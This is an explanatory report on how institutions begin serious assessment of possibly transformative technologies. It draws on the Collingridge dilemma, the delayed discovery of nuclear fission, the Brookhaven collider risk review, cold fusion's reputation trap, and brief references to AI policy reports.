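# How governments and academia begin serious assessment of emerging transformative technologies

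## What serious assessment means and why its timing matters

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction, the process that powers an atomic bomb, in 1933. The United States did not make a major commitment to building the bomb until 1942.

A transformative technology is one that, if it worked, would change economies, warfare or daily life on a very large scale. Often someone describes such a technology years before any university or government looks into it properly, and historians, sociologists and policy researchers study this gap. Some of these early descriptions turn out to be right, and the delay may then mean the loss of lives, money or a lead over a rival. Institutions lose nothing by ignoring the descriptions that turn out to be wrong, but it can be very hard to tell which are which while the question is open.

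Serious assessment means funded study by competent people that addresses a stated question and whose findings reach someone able to act on them. A report that sits unread in a ministry's files doesn't qualify, however good it is. Nor does a panel of eminent people who meet to discuss a technology's implications with no question to answer. A study can be serious whether it confirms a claim or finds it false.

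### A ladder of attention

Institutions usually go from ignoring a subject to assessing it in several steps. This report distinguishes five, because each leaves evidence that an outsider can check.

| Step | Observable marker | What is usually still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A dated letter, memo or meeting minute | Anyone obliged to answer |
| Published argument | An article or book that critics can cite and rebut | Money, and a reader with authority |
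| Funded research | A grant or budget line with named investigators | An official who has asked for the answer |
| Commissioned official study | A written question from a government or academy, and a report delivered in reply | Any follow-up once the report is out |
| Permanent body with staff and powers | A payroll, a recurring budget, and legal powers such as the right to demand information | Protection against a change of government |

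Funded research can already amount to serious assessment if the funder is in a position to use the answer. More often, serious assessment happens at a higher level, when a government or an academy of sciences requests an answer to a written question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, is the second edition in a series started by governments that attended a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations, leaving governments to decide what to do about the findings.

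The steps measure only how much attention a subject receives, so a false claim can reach as high a step as a true one. A subject can also skip steps, stay on one for decades or move back down.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known explanation of why delay matters even if institutions eventually assess a technology seriously. He set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which drew on nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car.

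Collingridge's argument starts with a new technology that is easy to change because few firms depend on it and its designers have not settled on a form. Its harms are mostly unknown, because they depend on what engineers will build with it, how many people will buy it and how those people will change their habits. Without evidence of harm, nobody can justify restricting it. The evidence arrives once the technology has spread, but by then other technologies rely on it, investors have sunk money into it, and many people want it to stay as it is. Collingridge called this entrenchment. The cost of correcting a mistaken decision, which he called the control cost, has risen, and so has the time it takes. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" and notes that he did not think the problem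 insurmountable.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, where he set out ways to ease it. Collingridge thought human error unavoidable, so he advised choosing technologies in which mistakes cost little. He recommended keeping several options open, using many small units rather than a few enormous ones, and favouring low fixed costs wherever nobody knows what a correction would cost. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs of an inflexible technology.

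He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners, afraid of shortages, assume generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast then looks correct, and the planners never find out whether a smaller system would have been enough.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out that societies might stop developing new technologies altogether if they took Collingridge's cautious criteria seriously.

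The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restates the dilemma as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives an example of each mistake. American stem-cell research fell behind after restrictions in 2001, and governments are now struggling with the harms of social media after doing nothing for two decades.

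### How far the dilemma holds

In its strongest form, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks, which is plainly untrue. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues against this view in detail.

Even when little is known about a new technology, it may do harm in familiar ways. Most of the damage that industry does to health and the environment comes through flows of material and energy, meaning what a process burns, emits and leaves behind as waste. Because even a disruptive invention leaves the periodic table unchanged, as the article puts it, chemists can often trace these flows without knowing much about the machine that produces them.

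People also overstate how hard it is to control a technology once it is in wide use. The United States cleaned up its cars even though it started only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Tighter controls on coal-fired power stations helped cut the estimated annual deaths attributed to them in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Supporters of regulation commonly lose at first, but as an industry grows, its harms become harder to dismiss and engineers show that the remedies are affordable.

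People can avoid disaster even when their knowledge stays poor. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear plant or a national air-traffic system could fail, but operators have kept accidents rare by adding layers of redundant equipment, training and procedure. Few people campaign to reduce these safeguards.

But the dilemma still holds in some cases, according to the same article. Control came slowly, and after much argument, when the mechanism of harm had first to be discovered, as when chemists in the 1970s found that chlorofluorocarbons destroy stratospheric ozone. Control is also difficult when the harm depends on how people respond to a product, as with smartphones and road safety, or when one name covers such a loose group of methods and aims that nobody can say exactly what a rule should apply to. The article places nanotechnology, synthetic biology, climate engineering and artificial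 intelligence in this last category. The criticism of the dilemma is therefore sound for exhaust pipes but least reassuring for technologies that might be transformative.

For regulators to catch up successfully, the harm must also still be preventable by the time they act. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where effects spread quickly and trigger one another, an early step based on little information might prevent the harm, while a much better informed step taken later might achieve nothing.

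Other critics question how Collingridge framed the problem. Liebert and Schmidt doubt three assumptions they find in it, about time, knowledge and who holds power. They note that he was never specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also think that modern research is often purpose-driven from the outset, so assessors can examine its aims long before there is a product whose effects they could measure. Genus and Stirling report a related objection, that a simple split between early and late misses the long middle of development, when designers and users are still working out what a technology is for. Their own worry is that Collingridge's preference for small, reversible steps is poorly suited to a problem like climate change, which seems to call for large and urgent ones.

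Knowledge about a technology tends to arrive late, and control tends to get harder, at rates that vary widely between technologies. The timing of assessment matters because assessment can provide that knowledge earlier, while changing course is still easy. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two ways out of this dilemma, either keeping regulation flexible or studying a technology's possible futures as early as possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leans towards rules that mainly produce evidence, such as public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events.

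### Two ways to be wrong

Someone may claim early on that a technology will work, or that it will cause harm. An institution can take the claim seriously or dismiss it, and the claim may be true or false.

| | The claim is true | The claim is untrue |
|---|---|---|
| **Taken up** | Early knowledge, while the technology is still easy to steer | **False alarm**: wasted money and talent, needless controls, lost benefits |
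| **Turned away** | **Wrongful dismissal**: harm that someone could have prevented, or an advance that goes to others | Correct rejection, at almost no cost |

Statisticians call a wrongful dismissal a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. The two errors have different kinds of consequences. A wrongful dismissal can last for decades if the person who makes it has enough standing. Genus and Stirling recount how the findings of one man, Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Neglecting a claim about a benefit causes a different kind of loss. Stanford University's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) warns that a country that innovates too slowly loses the technical, economic and security advantages of moving first.

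False alarms are harder to find than many people assume. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, covered only cases in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary preventive action but found no suitable ones. For the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions. The risk was real in about a third of them, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Only four met the study's definition of a false alarm, meaning that a government had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it.

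The count of four false alarms among 88 alleged cases probably makes caution look better than it is. The definition excludes any scare that did damage without leading to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, after which vaccination rates in Britain fell. A list of allegations, most of them from a handful of authors, also can't show how common false alarms are compared with real warnings that were wrongly dismissed, because that would take a full count of both.

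The American swine flu programme of 1976, one of the four, was expensive. After a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one, President Ford decided to immunise the whole population, with $135 million for vaccine. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the programme itself led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, the kind of reversible choice that Collingridge recommended. Officials judged that distribution would then take too long. They remembered 1957, when only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the outbreaks became massive, and some 70,000 died.

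Most of that cost came from acting on the claim, not from studying it. Hansen and Tickner make the same distinction when they don't count a decision to investigate a risk as regulation. A study that finds nothing still spends money on salaries, takes up good people's time, and may make a bad idea seem more respectable. Because these drawbacks are usually small, a claim can merit a modest inquiry at a much lower probability than it would need to merit a ban.

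Public argument often blurs that difference. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, since a risk that nobody studies generates no evidence. They show how industries have exploited this by calling for more research before any action, which helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose that regulation should first aim to get risks identified and studied. They criticize an article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who want strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The two positions are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests, because paying for a study commits a government to very little.

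### Funding a technology and assessing it

When a technology receives heavy funding, it matters which question the money is meant to answer. Heavy spending is in a sense serious attention, but an inquiry into whether a device will work may meet every part of the definition of serious assessment without examining the device's consequences.

Funding tends to go towards building technologies rather than assessing them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that this is because the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete, immediate and available to particular people, while the harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. Public support for research rests on the presumption that innovation mostly does good. Formal technology assessment, which tries to study effects in advance, has seldom guided decisions as its founders hoped, and has often become a mere procedure. Genus and Stirling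 find a similar bias in European Union policy, which tends to treat innovation as good in itself, start from what established players are already developing, and then look for problems it might solve.

Stanford University puts federal support for AI research in the billions of dollars and private spending at ten to a hundred times more. These totals don't show how much is spent on studying the hazards. Birhane and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, read 100 prominent machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and recorded the values expressed in each. They found far more concern with how well systems perform than with users' rights or ethical principles, which suggests where researchers' priorities lay.

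Governments can also change which aspect of a technology they focus on while paying it just as much attention. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit was about safety, and governments on several continents founded AI safety institutes around that time. Two years later, Chesterman notes, the British and American institutes had new names, and the 2025 summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action". Many attendees thought it was closer to a trade show.

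## Why experts dismiss claims that later prove right

Officials and editors who receive a strange claim ask someone who knows the subject, so the mistaken rejection of a true claim usually begins with an expert. Experts reject true claims for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. They may mistake the limits of the methods they know for limits set by nature, or see no proof and stop investigating. They may also be judging a field close to their own but outside it, or the dangers of work they badly want to do.

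### "No known method" and "no possible method"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of drawing power from the atom were "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later, and writers have since cited the remark as an example of an eminent scientist's mistaken prediction.

How wrong Rutherford was about atomic power depends on which report of his remarks is accurate. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as criticizing only people who thought it possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, does not include this qualification and calls these expectations "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried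 the heading "A theory exploded".

The narrow claim was sound. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, had fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit used for the energy of single particles), far more than the proton brought in. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, as Badash and colleagues explain. With protons of one million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the splits released. A stronger beam would have increased the energy used and the energy released in the same proportion. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, compares the scheme to making antimatter at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to burn as fuel.

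The energy balance changes if one reaction sets off the next, because energy no longer has to be supplied to each projectile (Europhysics News, 2011). Leo Szilard thought of this after reading a report in *The Times* of Rutherford's speech, according to Adams (2013) in *Anniversary*, but nobody in 1933 knew of a reaction that would set off another in this way.

Rutherford seems not to have ruled out atomic energy entirely. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, goes further and suggests that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a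 terrible weapon, but this is a guess about his motive. Rutherford also assured an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", though apparently many years before the speech.

The remark to Smithells is closer to a real mistake than the moonshine speech, because it treats the lack of a known method as a fact about nature. Robert Millikan, head of the California Institute of Technology, made the same mistake in public. He argued, from good measurements, that only the heavy radioactive elements would release energy by breaking apart, and that these made up less than one per cent of all matter. He concluded that people were powerless to do "any titanic physical damage". But one per cent of the earth's crust is a great deal of material, and light elements can release energy by joining together.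 The astronomer Arthur Eddington had already proposed in 1920 that this kept the stars hot.

### Noddack's unproved suggestion

Millikan claimed to know more than he did. The physicists who disregarded a suggestion by the German chemist Ida Noddack had a better excuse, because she had not proved it.

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium, the heaviest element then known, with neutrons. Some of the radioactivity this produced lost half its strength every 13 minutes. To find its source, Fermi dissolved the uranium, added a manganese salt and made manganese dioxide settle out of the solution. The 13-minute activity settled out with it, whereas known radioactive elements between lead and uranium stayed in solution under the same procedure. He cautiously inferred that he might have made element 93, the one after uranium.

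Noddack replied later that year in a paper translated in full in *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções* (Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares, 2025). She objected that Fermi had not checked polonium and had no good reason to stop at lead. She tried his procedure on nearly all the stable elements and found that many of them settled out with the manganese, as did polonium. Fermi's test therefore could not single out element 93. She then offered another explanation: when neutrons strike a heavy nucleus, "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (English version from Physics Today's *Ida Noddack*, 2016). She was describing nuclear fission, four years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence for it in Berlin.

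Almost every important group in the field knew of Noddack's paper, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, and she sent a copy to Rome. Fermi's group went back and ruled out polonium but did nothing about her larger suggestion. Pearson (2015) reports a personal reason from Emilio Segrè, a member of the group. Noddack and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43, which made them look prone to announcing results too early. Brazil, in *Ida Noddack and the trouble with element 43*, also points to the barriers she faced as a woman.

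Cordeiro and colleagues think that physics explains her reception better than personality does. In George Gamow's 1928 theory, a fragment leaving a nucleus must get through a barrier created by electrical repulsion. Its chance of doing so falls exponentially with Z₁Z₂/√Q, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the charges of the two pieces and Q is the energy released. If uranium emits an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), the product of the charges is 2 × 90 = 180. If it splits evenly, the product is 46 × 46 = 2,116. An even split also releases far more energy, which makes the barrier easier to get through, but not by enough to offset the larger charges. According to Pearson, the theory makes an even split 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the loss of an alpha particle.

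That figure holds only if the neutron strikes one cluster of particles and leaves the rest of the nucleus alone, an assumption Niels Bohr abandoned in 1936. At Christmas 1938, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that absorbs the neutron, wobbles, stretches and splits in the middle. In this model, the fission of uranium is unsurprising.

Physicists in 1934 had good grounds for thinking Noddack was probably wrong, but much weaker grounds for not checking. Frisch confirmed fission in January 1939 with a simple chamber that registers bursts of electric charge, and Pearson judges that the experiment would have been no harder in 1935. Fermi ran a very similar experiment while looking for alpha particles, but the thin aluminium foil he had wrapped around his uranium to keep out the background also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently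 saw the pulses produced by fission and blamed their electronics. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium, one of the fragments, and Meitner told him to throw the result away. A letter in Physics Today's *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* also credits her with urging Hahn and Strassmann, two years later, to run the more thorough test that identified the barium.

Noddack did not pursue the idea either, and Holden (1989), in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, doubts that she took it seriously herself. Still, physicists held the two explanations to different standards. They ignored fission because it lacked proof, but accepted element 93 based on a procedure that Noddack had shown to be unreliable. Fermi received the Nobel Prize in December 1938 partly for new elements that turned out to be fragments of uranium.

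### Judging a neighbouring field

Unlike Fermi and Segrè, who were nuclear physicists, Simon Newcomb was writing outside his field. He was an astronomer, and among the most famous American scientists of his time, when he published an essay on the prospects of the flying machine in October 1903. He argued that doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies its wing area by four and its weight by eight, so flight gets harder as machines get larger. He expected the first successful flyer to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He also wondered how an aeroplane could stop, since it would drop as soon as it slowed down. He accepted that the new century might discover forces that would carry people between continents, but he doubted that anyone could do it with steel, cloth and wire.

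The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later, in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, and a builder need not keep the same proportions as the machine grows. As for stopping, the Wrights had already landed gliders hundreds of times, and Wilbur had described their early glides to a society of engineers in Chicago in 1901. Newcomb reasoned well from general principles, but the evidence that mattered was in engineering journals.

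Governments can make a similar mistake when they choose whom to believe. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) describes the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The bomb was about twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and fallout landed on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, relied on calculations by nuclear scientists when he told reporters that the radioactivity would soon fall to roughly normal levels. At the time, researchers knew little about how such exposure affected people. One of the crew died that September, and others later developed cancer.

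The experts' lack of the right speciality explains only part of this failure. The American team that predicted the men would recover within about a month included a blood specialist, and Japanese physicians doubted the prediction. The commission offering reassurance had also helped set off the bomb.

### Experts and the risks of their own work

Physicists have wondered since the 1970s whether smashing heavy nuclei together could create a new kind of matter that would swallow the Earth. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that a committee met in private in 1979 to consider the question before Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory upgraded an accelerator. The committee produced a one-page report, but the laboratory director's office now has no official record of it.

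Twenty years later, the fear became public when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The worst scenario involved a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of particles called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. The laboratory commissioned a review from the physicists Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek.

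They gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist and that the collider could not make them. They also noted that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and they used its survival to calculate upper limits on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run. The limits ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. They wrote that even the weakest limit left "a comfortable margin of error".

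In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) explains that a tiny probability can still be a large risk if the loss is large enough. With six billion people alive, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone is compatible with an expected 600,000 deaths. A second team of physicists had derived a limit of 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run and declared that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But that would amount to 50 million such runs, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1, so their limit would not exclude disaster over that period. Kent noted that these figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk might be far lower. He calculated that a limit in line with existing policy on radiation hazards would be about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if one ignored future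 generations.

The Brookhaven reviewers conceded the point in a second version, where they removed the reassuring phrases, tightened their limits about tenfold and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They now relied on the theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient on their own. Kent accepts this as an adequate scientific reply and notes that most physicists find the theory convincing, but he objects to how the laboratory handled the revision. The government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

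The reviewers were almost certainly right to dismiss the strangelet fear, but they defended their conclusion with an argument that few regulators would accept from a company. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out that American agencies often step in when a private product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Johnson wants courts to be able to review risky experiments, because an agency that runs a laboratory is badly placed to judge it. Kapusta thinks better communication with the public would calm unreasonable fears. It might, but it would not have caught the error at Brookhaven, which an outside reader found by checking the reasoning. Kent proposes that society agree on acceptable limits well before any experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it.

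### Clarke and Barber on resistance

In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken predictions into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In a "failure of imagination", the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the expert does not accept that they might exist. Clarke put the sceptics about flight in the first group and Rutherford in the second.

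Newcomb fits well enough, but Rutherford's hints about neutrons suggest that he did allow for undiscovered facts. The reception of Noddack's idea fits both descriptions. Physicists lacked some knowledge, since nobody yet pictured the nucleus as a wobbling drop. But Pearson points out that by 1934 they already had the measurements they needed to calculate that a splitting uranium nucleus would release enormous energy and spare neutrons, a calculation Fermi apparently never did.

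The American sociologist Bernard Barber published the classic study of scientists' resistance to discoveries in the journal *Science* in 1961. He observed that historians had written much more about resistance from churches and the public. He traced scientists' resistance to existing theories, habits of method and religious belief, and also to social causes such as professional standing, specialisation and age. In one of his examples, the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name was missing from a paper he sent to the British Association. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

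Barber's causes overlap in practice. Noddack was a chemist correcting physicists, her idea contradicted the accepted theory, and her reputation had already suffered over element 43, so her case cannot show which cause mattered most.

### The claims that the lists leave out

Clarke and Barber both chose their cases because the experts had turned out to be wrong, so the cases can show how experts come to dismiss correct claims, but not how often they do.

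Suppose experts hear 1,000 bold claims, of which ten are true, and accept only five, all of them true. They have rejected 995 claims and been right about 990 of them. Someone who later collects stories of vindicated outsiders will find five and may conclude that experts are closed-minded. The experts' record might still be poor if the five discoveries they rejected were valuable enough and a quick test would have identified them.

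Collections of dismissed claims that later proved right omit the ones that proved wrong, such as one discussed in Noddack's paper. In 1934 Odolen Koblic announced that he had extracted element 93 from water used to wash uranium ore at Joachimsthal in Bohemia. He named it bohemium, described its chemistry and gave its atomic mass, and newspapers around the world repeated the story. He then sent Noddack two samples. Chemical analysis and X-rays showed silver, tungsten and vanadium compounds but no element 93, and Koblic withdrew the claim. Noddack was right about bohemium and fission, but her claim about element 43, which some scientists accepted for years, was wrong.

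Atomic energy attracted many claims that failed. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and newspapers later calculated that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and found convincing reasons in their calculations why it would not. Two chemists announced cold fusion in 1989, but most physicists rejected the claim and nobody has since vindicated it.

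Studies that count both kinds of error are rare because few people outside scientific journals keep records of what they turned down. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, including those that the journals rejected and others later published. On the whole, the editors and reviewers judged well, since the papers they rated lower later received fewer citations. Yet the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Citations measure influence, not truth, and medical manuscripts differ greatly from proposals for new sources of energy. But if the pattern holds more widely, experts are good at sorting ordinary work and worst at recognising rare exceptions, which would include transformative technologies.

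### What an outsider can ask

An official with no training in physics cannot check Gamow's exponent, but can find out whether an expert dismisses a claim because the expert considers it impossible, because nobody has demonstrated it, or because it lies outside the expert's field.

An expert who answers "impossible" should be able to name the physical law that forbids it and say whether that law rules out every method or only those that people have tried. Rutherford's arithmetic ruled out proton beams but did not apply to a chain reaction. "Undemonstrated" is a weaker answer, roughly what an American review said about molecular manufacturing in 2006, and it should lead to asking what a test would cost and who could run it. An expert who admits to being outside the field can usually name someone inside it, though the right field is not always obvious. For instance, people who build AI systems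 have no special training in forecasting when those systems will reach a given ability.

Sometimes the only people qualified to assess a project's risk also want it to go ahead, as at Brookhaven. An official can then insist on deciding how much risk is acceptable before anyone calculates the actual risk, and can pay someone with no stake in the result to check the reasoning.

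## How a subject becomes disreputable and how it recovers

A subject can get such a bad name that scientists stop reading new evidence about it, rather than judging each claim on its merits, and anyone who does read the evidence loses standing with colleagues. The philosopher Huw Price calls this a reputation trap. Scientists avoid the subject to protect their reputations, and those already associated with it cannot argue their way out because nobody listens to them. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) uses cold fusion, the supposed joining of atomic nuclei at room temperature, as its main example.

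### How cold fusion fell into the trap

Fusion, the process that keeps stars hot, requires light nuclei, such as those of deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen), to get through an electrical barrier like the one in Gamow's theory. At room temperature they almost never do.

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, so that deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. They said the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Fleischmann was among the most distinguished electrochemists of his time. They announced the result early partly because they feared that a rival at Brigham Young University would announce first.

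Physicists had a strong reason to doubt cold fusion. Producing one watt takes about a trillion deuterium fusion reactions a second, according to *Mechanisms for Amplification of fusion Reaction Rates in Solids (MARRS)* (Schenkel, 2026), a presentation for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). About half of those reactions release a neutron, and a good detector can register fusion at a tenth of a reaction a second. A noticeably warm cell should therefore have produced far more neutrons than the small, irregular bursts researchers have reported. A sceptical blog post, Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), makes a similar objection about missing gamma rays. Supporters answer that the heat may come from an unknown nuclear process, which makes the claim harder to test and even more surprising.

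In *Gatekeeping* (2026), Messinger, Metzler and Price trace what happened next. They are sympathetic to the field, and two of them work on a government-funded project in it.

The claim failed publicly within weeks. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. On 1 May researchers from the California Institute of Technology attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society. One of them, Nathan Lewis, objected that hot spots in the liquid could have distorted the measurements, that the heat might be stored chemical energy, and that the pair had run too few control experiments.

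Many of the failed replications were weaker evidence against cold fusion than they looked. Fleischmann and Pons had published only a short paper, which did not properly explain how to prepare the palladium, so other groups had to improvise. The pair reportedly saw excess heat in only 10 to 20% of their electrodes, while a well-known attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested just one. Even if the pair were right, a single electrode would have shown nothing at least 80% of the time. But an effect that comes and goes for unknown reasons is very hard to refute, because its supporters can explain away any negative result.

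Ridicule followed in March 1990, when David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered whether "unrestrained mockery, even a little unqualified vituperation" would have finished cold fusion off sooner. He offered two models of healthy confidence: Rutherford, who had dismissed atomic power as moonshine, and Lord Kelvin, who had used a mistaken age for the sun to dismiss all of geology. *Nature*'s editors had reason to be hard on cold fusion, because the journal's editor, John Maddox, had drawn heavy criticism in 1988 for publishing a paper that seemed to support homeopathy.

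Funders and journals withdrew from cold fusion at about the same time. In November 1989 a US Department of Energy panel advised against special funding or research centres for the field, but favoured "modest support" for careful experiments. One of its chairmen, the physicist Norman Ramsey, had threatened to resign unless the report admitted that nobody could yet say for certain whether all the claims were true or false. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, sent *Physical Review Letters* a paper proposing experiments to test a possible mechanism. The journal's reviewers rejected it with what he considered contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society.

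After that, few scientists looked at new evidence. In December 1993 the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi told the physics faculty at the University of Rome about experiments that seemed to answer Lewis's objections. American and Japanese groups had reported that excess heat almost always appeared once the metal held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. His friend David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist, watched the senior professors listen politely and thought they "did not hear what Franco was saying".

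Newcomers could see that interest in the subject could harm their careers and reputations. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, recalled that others who had tried it considered it "a career ender". In 2009 the American physicist Rob Duncan examined an Israeli experiment for the television programme *60 Minutes* and said that the excess heat looked real. An angry professor from an Ivy League university then phoned him, refused to review the data and called people like him charlatans.

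Price thinks such reactions rest on circular reasoning, in which scientists ignore new results because they "know" that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know it because attempts to repeat the experiment failed in 1989. Sociologists call it boundary work when scientists try to mark some people or ideas as outside science. Advocates of molecular manufacturing also faced it.

Disrepute also made cold fusion research worse. Goodstein noticed that papers in the field almost never appeared in refereed journals and so missed the usual scrutiny. Researchers were reluctant to criticise one another because they did not want to give outsiders more grounds to attack the field. Cranks flourished, which gave other scientists a better reason to stay away than they had at the start.

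### What later searches found

None of this shows that cold fusion is real, since a subject can be both disreputable and false. In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to reassess it. A third found the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions at least partly convincing, including one who found it completely convincing. Nearly all agreed that funders should consider well-designed individual proposals, but some researchers in the field complained that funding stayed as scarce as before.

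Price fairly treats a split like that as a reason to look further. He was less successful at judging individual inventors. After writing about cold fusion in 2015, he bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years either Andrea Rossi or Robert Godes would produce fairly convincing evidence of a device that gave off substantial excess heat. He lost in mid-2019, when three judges, all physicists, decided that neither man had done so. A few months earlier, Price had written that Godes's company was much more likely than not to have what it claimed.

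Someone alert to unfair ridicule can end up giving too much credit to the people who suffer it. In 2022 Price estimated at least an 80% chance that Clean Planet, a Japanese company, had a genuine effect. The Japanese business press expected a boiler based on its technology to be on sale in 2023. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues still described a working prototype reactor as a future possibility.

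In 2015 Google began a better test, paying about 30 researchers at several universities and a national laboratory to search for cold fusion with modern equipment. It kept the project confidential until 2019. The researchers found no excess heat or other sign of the effect, though *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*, a University of Maryland statement, says they learned a good deal about how metals absorb hydrogen. They also struggled to create the conditions that believers think necessary, so they did not consider the question closed.

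This negative result greatly improved the subject's standing, because other institutions could now point out that Google had looked. The European Union mentioned Google's work when it described a grant of almost €4 million for similar research. Gotzmer said his Navy group "got our impetus" from the Google paper. Forsley (2026), in *The Trajectory of Recent Solid State Fusion Results*, jointly credits Google and NASA with prompting two later American programmes, though he has long worked in the field.

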